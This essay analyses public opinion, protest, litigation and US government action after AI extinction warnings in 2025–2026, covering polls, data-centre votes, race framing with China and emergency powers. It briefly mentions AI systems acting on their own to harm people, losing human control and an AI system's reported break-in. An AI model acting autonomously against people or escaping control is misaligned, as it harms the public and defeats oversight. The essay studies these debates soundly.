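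Messages about jobs did best. The three messages about children also did well, with the most consistent scores. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people don't seem to reject a message merely because the danger is enormous.

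The method only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't measure how many people the jobs or extinction messages persuaded. Choosing a message on a screen is also much easier than writing to a representative, and Trippenbach and colleagues didn't check whether anyone wrote to one. In their own focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning jobs message may therefore fail to prompt the political action that the test was meant to measure.

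All four authors work for organisations with a professional interest in public campaigns or policy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one is at the communications agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They consider extinction a real danger, so they have no obvious motive to play it down. But people who design messages have an interest in finding that the right message can mobilise the public.

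The paper also draws on surveys that Seismic ran in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet 57 per cent were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. In various polls the paper cites, around 60 per cent were also concerned about losing control of AI. The questions were worded differently, but the results suggest that about as many people worry about losing control of AI as about its effect on jobs. If so, talk of extinction stops engaging people after they have begun to worry, when they decide what matters most and what to do.

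### Three explanations from psychology

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after a year, far more than most people guess, so a forecast in which AI improves itself within months feels unrealistic to them. The third is the self-reference effect, by which people remember and engage with information better when it relates to their own lives. Most people know someone who has lost a job, so they can relate to warnings about unemployment more easily than to warnings about an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

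The paper concedes that nobody has tested these mechanisms directly on warnings about AI, but its examples support the third explanation much better than the first. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, showed mass death and still got people to pay attention. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Both were stark reminders of death, and people didn't turn away from either. Trippenbach and colleagues say the film succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That explanation depends on what viewers could picture and leaves little for the fear of death to explain.

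They recommend campaigning first on jobs and children, then turning the demand for action into general rules such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm. A rule that makes a company test a chatbot for its effect on teenagers could create an agency able to test for greater dangers later. They admit that the effort might stop at age limits for chatbots.

### The resignation that people noticed

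Ten months after that paper, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic, and his warning about extinction reached a very large audience. He wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" and that this was "not a marketing stunt", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, though he still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked earlier.

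By 10 September the post had more than 150 million views, by the count of Forlini (2026). X counts every appearance on a screen, including repeats, so many fewer people than that read it. Two earlier posts about leaving AI companies made similar complaints and drew far fewer views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026.

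Since the argument had hardly changed, Lichtenberg looks for the cause in the audience. Polls in February and March 2026 had shown opinion turning against data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI. By September many people were already angry with the industry. He also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible each time it is repeated. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that he was right.

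Other explanations are possible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had then signed a letter asking for tools to slow development. Coxon could point to an AI system that had already done something alarming, which Leike could not. This fits the self-reference effect fairly well, because a break-in is easier to picture than a superintelligence. Senior people also vouched for him. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Evan Hubinger and other Anthropic staff agreed in public, as did Paul Christiano, an early AI safety researcher who now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

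Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the risk had soared in "public salience". They are describing attention, which is easier to win than a high place among voters' priorities.

Politicians reacted before pollsters could measure public opinion. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause development, and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. They may have expected their voters to be frightened, but they were responding to a post on X, not to anything voters had yet done. AI safety had in any case become more visible in Washington by May, after Anthropic and OpenAI released models with strong hacking abilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*.

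### Four polls in three weeks

The first of four national polls, conducted for Politico, began on 13 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports its results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* followed on 18 September. It found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow development but not stop it. The other two are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The table paraphrases the main questions.

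| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | How great is the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Politico | Is AI good enough, so that development should pause, or should it continue for the benefits? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so or not at all 25% |
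| Quinnipiac | Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so? | People 52%, agents 33% |
| Quinnipiac | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, not at all 45% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | Too fast 64%, too slowly 8%, about right 27% |

Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent are concerned about human survival, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten it. When Politico asked about the size of the risk, only 37 per cent called it significant or almost certain. The 52 per cent who worry more about people than about agents have only said whom they would blame. They may also fear extinction, since a terrorist with an AI-designed virus might cause it.

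About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, and 26 per cent called the warnings marketing. Yet 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those leaders. In May, 78 per cent had told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. Many people apparently think the leaders are sincere about the danger but still don't want to rely on them. That attitude favours outside control, and 86 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if doing so slowed the companies down.

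### What changed after the warning

The high September figures are evidence that opinion rose only if earlier answers to similar questions were lower. Two of these questions have close earlier counterparts. In February, 63 per cent of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 per cent. Pew also recorded 16 per cent as "not sure", an answer that almost nobody gave AP-NORC. Without those people, Pew's figure is 75 per cent, which is higher than AP-NORC's figure after Coxon's post.

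Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm" rose by 11 points to 55 per cent between April 2025 and March 2026. In September it was 53 per cent. The most famous extinction warning in years had no visible effect on that share, although people who expect a catastrophe later may still find AI useful now.

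Even concern about extinction may have risen only modestly. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, before the extinction statement, found that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. In September 2026, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity. The questions were worded too differently for the two-point difference to be meaningful. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, describes concern as growing fast. The poll found that 53 per cent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans.

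Attitudes to AI had also soured well before Coxon resigned. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 31 to 27 per cent in a year, and fell more sharply among young adults. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. Someone who compared September 2026 only with the year before could credit Coxon with a change that had mostly happened already.

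Even a clear jump in September could have several causes. Politico's interviewers began five days after Coxon's post but only one day after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Before AP-NORC began on 24 September, Trump had called the fears a hoax, and Altman and Amodei had briefed the Security Council. A pollster could separate some of these causes by interviewing the same people repeatedly, or by using a survey already under way on 8 September and comparing people who answered just before Coxon's post with those who answered just after.

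None of the questions described here asked people to rank AI against inflation, health care or crime, so they don't measure salience. AP-NORC came closest, by asking what the government should prioritise within AI policy. About eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In the message test, by contrast, messages about jobs did much better than messages about extinction. "Human control" may be a better way to describe the danger, because it names something people want and doesn't require them to imagine their own deaths.

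### What people marched and voted about

Campaigns about extinction have attracted far more signatures than protesters. PauseAI, a group founded in the Netherlands in 2023 that wants an international halt to training the strongest models, brought about 60 people to Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. That September, a few protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. More than 100,000 people have signed, but signing takes little effort, and no government has adopted the ban.

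Far more people turned out over data centres. People protested against them across the United States in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77 per cent of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. Lichtenberg also cites a count by the monitoring group Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

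On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution. Bills and water are therefore the most likely explanation for the votes, especially as opinion had turned against data centres by March. Some voters may also have wanted to slow down superintelligence, but ballots don't record voters' reasons. Exit polls could have distinguished these motives.

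These votes gave citizens more power than anything else that happened that autumn, because a town can block a building. That power is limited, since a company that loses one site can look for another, and no town voted on what the computers should train. But if enough towns refused, the shortage of sites would slow all developers, including those who had never agreed to any pause.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Jobs and children were the two strongest themes in the message test, so campaign advisers may have reached the same conclusion as Trippenbach and colleagues. AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and the ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami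 means for AI policy* (2026). The article also reported that groups campaigning for safety did well, and it described strong AI legislation as much more likely, though a bill would still need Trump's signature. The election may therefore affect AI policy a great deal, even though few people seem to have voted because of AI.

Voters who cared about AI had no obvious party to support. Ortutay and Sanders report that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better able to handle it. Even for voters whose top concern was extinction, a general election would have been a poor way to express that concern.

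The lawsuit of 12 November has the clearest connection to warnings of extinction. Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group that had issued a statement on Coxon's departure in September, joined other nonprofits in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings about the threat to humanity.

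An injunction would be the strongest check on frontier developers that anyone outside government has yet obtained, but the obstacles are considerable. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's main law on unfair competition have had to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the worst harm lies in the future. Whatever the court decides, only a few organisations and a judge will have taken part, so the suit shows that warnings can lead to action without a mass movement.

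### Warnings that leave people with nothing to do

Warnings could also make people give up. Forlini, who reports on AI, wrote after Coxon's post that such messages leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries. He then mentioned the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He seems to believe the warnings and worry about them without going on to act, though one man's remark can't show how common this is. In Seismic's surveys, too, people described AI as something that happens to them.

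Research on fear in other fields suggests when this is likely. Kim Witte, a communication scholar, argued in 1992 that frightened people act on a danger if they think an action would help and that they can take it. Otherwise they try to get rid of the fear by denying the danger or refusing to think about it. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, most of them about health. They found that the messages generally worked, and worked better when they told people what to do. This counts against the idea that reminders of death are bound to repel an audience. But a person who has just read that superintelligence may kill everyone has no step to take that is equivalent to a smoker quitting.

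The emotion a warning arouses also matters. In a 2011 study of American elections, Nicholas Valentino and colleagues found that anger led people to take part in politics more reliably than anxiety did. Extinction warnings mostly produce anxiety. The growing anger that Rutgers measured is more promising for mobilising the public, but it began before the autumn's warnings, and people may be angry about jobs, bills or the executives themselves.

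The polls don't suggest that most Americans have given up. When Quinnipiac offered respondents four options for AI companies, 47 per cent wanted the companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. But people can hold these views and still think they have no influence over how AI develops. To find out, pollsters would need to ask them directly, and ask again after the next alarming post.

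The remedies proposed alongside the warnings mostly require action by people other than the public. Amodei addresses Congress and his competitors, and OpenAI proposes that laboratories agree on limits. A data-centre measure, by contrast, let people vote on a set day to stop a specific building. This complicates the lesson Trippenbach and colleagues draw from their message test. Data centres may have mobilised people because bills and water are close to home, as the researchers would expect, or because opponents had an effective way to act. If the second reason matters, campaigners who warn of extinction could gain more from a decision the public can influence than from a better message.

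## Whether emergency and race claims concentrate decisions

Claims that AI is an emergency or a race could reduce the public's part in decisions about it, even when the people making those claims want to increase it. A town can take months to decide on a data centre, with hearings, objections and a vote. If a machine might soon kill everyone, or a hostile government might build it first, months seem too long, and people are tempted to let a few decide quickly and in private.

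### How an issue leaves ordinary politics

The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described this process in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) and called it securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025), they kept the traditional idea that security is about survival, but applied it to the environment, the economy, society and politics as well as the military. They studied how people turn an issue into a security matter, which can happen whether or not the danger is real.

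Securitisation begins with a speaker, usually someone in authority, who claims that something valuable faces a mortal threat. The theory calls the threatened thing the referent object. An audience then accepts or refuses the claim. If it accepts, the speaker can ask for measures that people would normally reject, such as secret decisions or suspended rights. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, President Bush told Americans that terrorists threatened their way of life. Most agreed, and within seven weeks Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers.

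According to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, Buzan and his co-authors compared the speaker's claim to a bet or a promise because saying the words is itself an act. But Buzan and Wæver's later definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), requires a shared understanding of the threat within a political community, so a speaker who convinces nobody has not securitised the issue.

Executives, prizewinning scientists and a resigning engineer have all said that AI could kill everyone. The referent object in their warnings is humanity, which has no government to take exceptional measures for it. The speakers therefore have to persuade national governments, which answer to their own citizens and worry about one another. Speaking for humanity can also hide differences between people. Extinction would affect everyone, but an emergency measure might leave an American bank with access to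 the best model and a foreign hospital without it.

The theory is least clear about who the audience is. In September 2026 a majority of Americans told Politico that they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, so the public had largely accepted the claim. President Trump rejected it, calling talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, ABC News reported. His rejection mattered more than the public's acceptance because the president controls most of the emergency powers that anyone might use on AI. Critics complain that the theory's classic version gives political leaders too large a role, as E-International Relations notes, but leaders do seem to have had that role on this subject in Washington.

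By the theory's standard, the attempt to securitise extinction from AI had therefore failed in the United States by mid-September. The accord that Trump and six companies concluded two weeks later doesn't change this much, since a voluntary pact is hardly an exceptional measure. Whether the failure was a good thing depends on the size of the danger, which is outside the theory's scope. The political scientist Matthew Rendall has studied what he calls "macrosecuritisation failure" in the history of the atomic bomb, where governments did not treat a danger to everyone as the emergency it was.

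Trump refused, rejecting a claim about the survival of humanity by appealing to the contest with China, which many Americans also describe as a matter of survival.

### The race with China

Race framing is the claim that a rival will build a technology first unless we hurry. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. In an actual race, developers might cut corners on safety and governments might come into conflict. Talk of a race could cause the same problems before any race existed, if people believed it and acted on it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh granted that the talk reflected some real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

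Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge took a harder line in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this passage with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Ó hÉigeartaigh reasoned that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he could find only one country that talked as if it were. He and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, wrote in The Wire China that there is a race to AGI, but it is between American companies.

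The evidence comes mostly from Chinese policy documents and spending. China's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 calls only for exploring "development paths" for general AI. Beijing had made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would require. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, had raised around $2 billion in total, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

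This is good evidence against an open Chinese crash programme but weaker evidence against a hidden one. Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't appear to be racing "at any rate in public", and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The case also depends heavily on a small circle of collaborators, since the Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees with them and sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and another between the two superpowers.

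The claim that the US is in an AI race with China may be true, but it is also useful to American companies, which have used it for years to seek government money and lighter regulation. According to Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen's firm warned that California's safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every request, including looser copyright rules.

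Officials use the argument too. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety might leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Lawfare. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". When Senator Cruz announced a hearing in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers. In September 2026, he called the danger of extinction "scary as hell".

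People use the race with China to justify opposite policies. President Biden restricted sales of advanced chips to China to stay ahead, while Nvidia argued that America would win by selling China more of them. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls and Meta wanted lighter rules at home, and both cited the race. Race framing therefore makes some reasons more persuasive than others without determining what a government does. A proposal that is good for the public but useless against China is harder to win support for. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that anyone can get something done by attaching the word China to it.

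### When talk of a race can start one

A simple game shows how a false claim about a race could become true. Two governments each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to slow AI development or race. The table gives one government's payoffs, with higher numbers better. The other government faces the same payoffs.

| What happens | Payoff to you | Payoff to you in a prisoner's dilemma |
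|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| You race alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| You slow down alone | 0 | 0 |

In the game in the middle column, both sides do best when both slow down. But slowing down alone is the worst outcome for you, so your choice depends on the probability *p* that your rival slows down. If you slow down, you get 4 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which averages 4*p*. If you race, you get 3 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, which averages 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Slowing down is therefore at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, or when *p* is at least one half.

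Suppose you put the chance that your rival will slow down at 60 per cent. Slowing down is then worth 2.4 to you and racing 2.2, so you slow down. If an adviser persuades you that the chance is only 40 per cent, slowing down is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so you race. Your rival hears the same speeches, or sees you speeding up, and races too. Each of you ends up with 1 when you could have had 4, and the adviser can point to the rival's behaviour as proof of having been right.

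In the prisoner's dilemma, shown in the right-hand column, racing alone is worth 5, more than the 4 from slowing down together. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, racing averages 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is always one point more than the 4*p* from slowing down. You would race whatever you believed about the rival, so a speech about Chinese intentions can't cause this race. Only a change in the payoffs or an enforceable agreement could prevent it.

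Which game describes AI depends largely on what someone expects the winner to gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, and that a healthy lead would let America give up some of its advantage to improve safety. Someone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will gain lasting dominance will value racing alone very highly, and so will face a prisoner's dilemma. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, pointed out in Time in 2023 that the winner of such a race may be the AI itself. If that danger cut the value of racing alone to 2 and of racing together to 0, racing would average 2*p* and slowing down 4*p*, so slowing down would never be worse.

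In this game, people who believe an extinction warning find racing less attractive, so they need less trust in the rival to slow down. Race framing discourages slowing down by reducing their trust in the rival and, often, by making losing look worse. If you think slowing down alone means subjugation, and score it −4 instead of the table's 0, slowing down makes sense only if you are at least five-sixths sure that the rival will too.

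Many speakers make both claims at once. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Later that year, Wang, Dan Hendrycks and former Google chief Eric Schmidt warned that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that Altman and Amodei also hold that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do. A listener who hears that AI could kill everyone and that China will build it regardless may well conclude that the only decision left is who builds it first.

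Unlike the players in the game, real governments choose repeatedly, watch each other and can sign agreements. They can also misjudge each other badly, because AI, as Rendall and colleagues observe, is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so beliefs about a rival's progress depend more on what people say. There is little direct evidence that American talk has changed Chinese plans. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant there said that the plan made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's account of the mechanism at work, and it doesn't show that Beijing sped up.

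Even if China does not respond, race framing can affect who makes decisions at home. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Race framing also implies that any delay helps the rival, and public participation takes time.

### What the US government did in 2026

The American government took several unusual steps on AI in 2026, which offer a rough test of whether talk of extinction concentrates power. If it does, we would expect officials to have cited extinction as a reason for these steps, or at least to have taken them when such talk was most prominent.

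The first attempt came in the spring, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities and the White House prepared an order for a voluntary system of reviewing models. Trump abandoned the order. According to Lawfare, people around him feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Lawfare considered the plan about as mild as a serious response could be. One source said that the order was "just something doomers wanted", so its association with fears of extinction apparently counted against it.

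On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 after all, citing cyber security and competition. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists stronger cyber defences, protection of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and continued American leadership in AI. The order opens by crediting that leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement, as the Al Habtoor Research Centre notes.

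The order was published, but the public could not see much of what it set up. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, uses classified tests to decide which models the order covers. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relies on broad presidential discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency must publish a draft rule and answer public comments. He also noted that the order never explains what the 30 days of access are for. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned clients that the benchmarks might never become public.

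The government went much further ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Export law can treat access by a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, so a company that can't check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a product from everyone. Anthropic withdrew both models, and they returned on 1 July. According to PYMNTS, the administration again cited security. Nobody in the administration is reported to have mentioned extinction.

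This episode comes closest to what Buzan and colleagues had in mind. An official body acted within days, without a hearing or a vote, against a product that Americans were already using. But the action was still partly within normal politics, because Congress had delegated this power in the 2018 export-control law, years before anyone used it on a chatbot, and had exempted decisions under that law from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

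Later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-vetted partners, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. No law required this, and according to Tom's Hardware, the United States had no legal authority at the time to make companies submit models for review before release. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products, so it had good reason to cooperate. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the result licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it "opaque, almost vibes-based".

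By August the government had written the framework required by the June order, which was meant to settle how the testing works. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covers, who may see it, or whether companies may also share their models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Members of Congress could read the June order and their research service's explanation of it, but outsiders couldn't tell which members, if any, had seen the framework.

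On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. The name suggests the danger that Altman and Amodei had described at the United Nations eleven days earlier. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests a concern with national security, which could include rogue machines, foreign hackers or Chinese competition. The task force is the only one of these steps that came after the autumn's warnings of extinction, so it is the only one they could have prompted. A task force under an intelligence official is likely to do much of its work in secret, whatever the reason for creating it.

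On this evidence, talk of extinction did not directly concentrate power in the American government. The strongest measures came in June, three months before the autumn warnings, and officials justified them on cybersecurity grounds. The officials may also have had unstated reasons, and Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do certainly influenced them. But a warning that a model can break into computers differs from a warning that it may kill everyone, because experts can already test the first.

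Rivalry with China helped stop the mild early order, and the June order cited it as a reason to keep regulation light. Stratfor then argued that the June controls might help Chinese rivals win. In these cases, race framing mostly protected the companies' freedom to decide, while the claim of a cyber emergency moved some decisions from companies to officials. Voters and most legislators had little part in either kind of decision.

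Decisions may also have become concentrated because officials were unprepared. In criticizing the June measures, Khan argued that officials had dismissed the risks and so had hired no experts and done no preparatory work, which left them improvising when a model alarmed them. If he is right, dismissing a warning can also lead to secret and hurried decisions.

### Danger as a reason for more oversight

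High stakes can also strengthen the case for public control. People want independent inspectors for airlines but not for hairdressers, because an airline's mistake can kill hundreds. The same reasoning underlies Altman's proposed licensing agency, Amodei's outline for legislation, and the duties on the largest risks in the EU's AI Act, which elected representatives debated and passed. An essay in the winter 2025 issue of New Humanist, which otherwise warns that fear of AI will lead to emergency powers, credits the Act with clear rules and a right to complain. Its main criticism is that the Act has no expiry date to force legislators to reconsider it.

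A belief in mortal danger can also make treaties possible. In the game above, an agreement with inspections would make each side more confident that the other was slowing down, and if both thought racing might kill them, they would have a reason to let inspectors in. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments could enforce limits on AI forever, because better algorithms will let people do more with ordinary hardware. But they think joint research on safety might succeed where other agreements fail. Such research would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

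Some secrecy is also warranted. If the government published the exercises it uses to test models' hacking abilities, developers could train their models to do well on them, and criminals could learn which attacks worry officials most. The same reasoning has applied to the design of atomic bombs. But it justifies keeping only technical details secret, not the rules. The government could disclose who decides which models to test, how long a review may last, how a company can appeal and how many models it has held back, without helping hackers. Congress could examine the classified details behind closed doors, as its intelligence committees already do with spy agencies.

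Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, partly defended the June order. She thought it provided the framework for a workable system and objected chiefly that it wasn't mandatory. Heath, writing three days later on the same website, objected to the discretion the order gave officials. A law could meet both objections by binding both the companies and the officials.

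### Rules written before the emergency

Such a law would take time, and emergency powers are usually justified on the grounds that there is no time to spare. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly". The New Humanist essay replies that speed rarely leaves room for public debate.

Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, rejected this choice between speed and deliberation in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011). She argued that leaders who declare an emergency tend to claim there is no time to think, so citizens must leave the decision to them. But people act well in emergencies when they have done the thinking beforehand. Someone who has learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation can start chest compressions within seconds because researchers and teachers have already worked out the steps. Scarry also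 described Canadian communities that agree in advance how they will help one another in a disaster. She applied the same idea to war, where the US Constitution requires Congress to deliberate before the country fights.

For AI this would mean deciding before an emergency who may stop a model, on what evidence and for how long. A law might, for example, let the Commerce Department withdraw a model for ten days if tests showed that it could hack hospitals or power grids. The department would have to give its reasons to the company and Congress on the first day and publish a summary by the tenth, when the ban would end unless a judge extended it. Under such a law officials could have acted just as fast on 12 June, but they would have had to justify the ban to a judge by 22 June or let the models return. The models were gone for 19 days. Citizens could also have debated the length of the ban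 and the standard of evidence while Congress was writing the law. They had no chance to do so in June.

The comparison with resuscitation is limited because hearts stop in a few well-understood ways, while an AI emergency may be unlike anything legislators imagined. This is a serious problem for rules about what to do, but a smaller one for rules about who decides, because a requirement to inform Congress works just as well for an unfamiliar danger.

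Advance rules can also fail because nobody enforces them. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 required Congress to consider every six months whether each declared emergency should end, but for decades Congress largely ignored this requirement. For more than 45 years, presidents annually renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president may veto. A rule that emergency powers lapse unless Congress votes to renew them would be harder to neglect.

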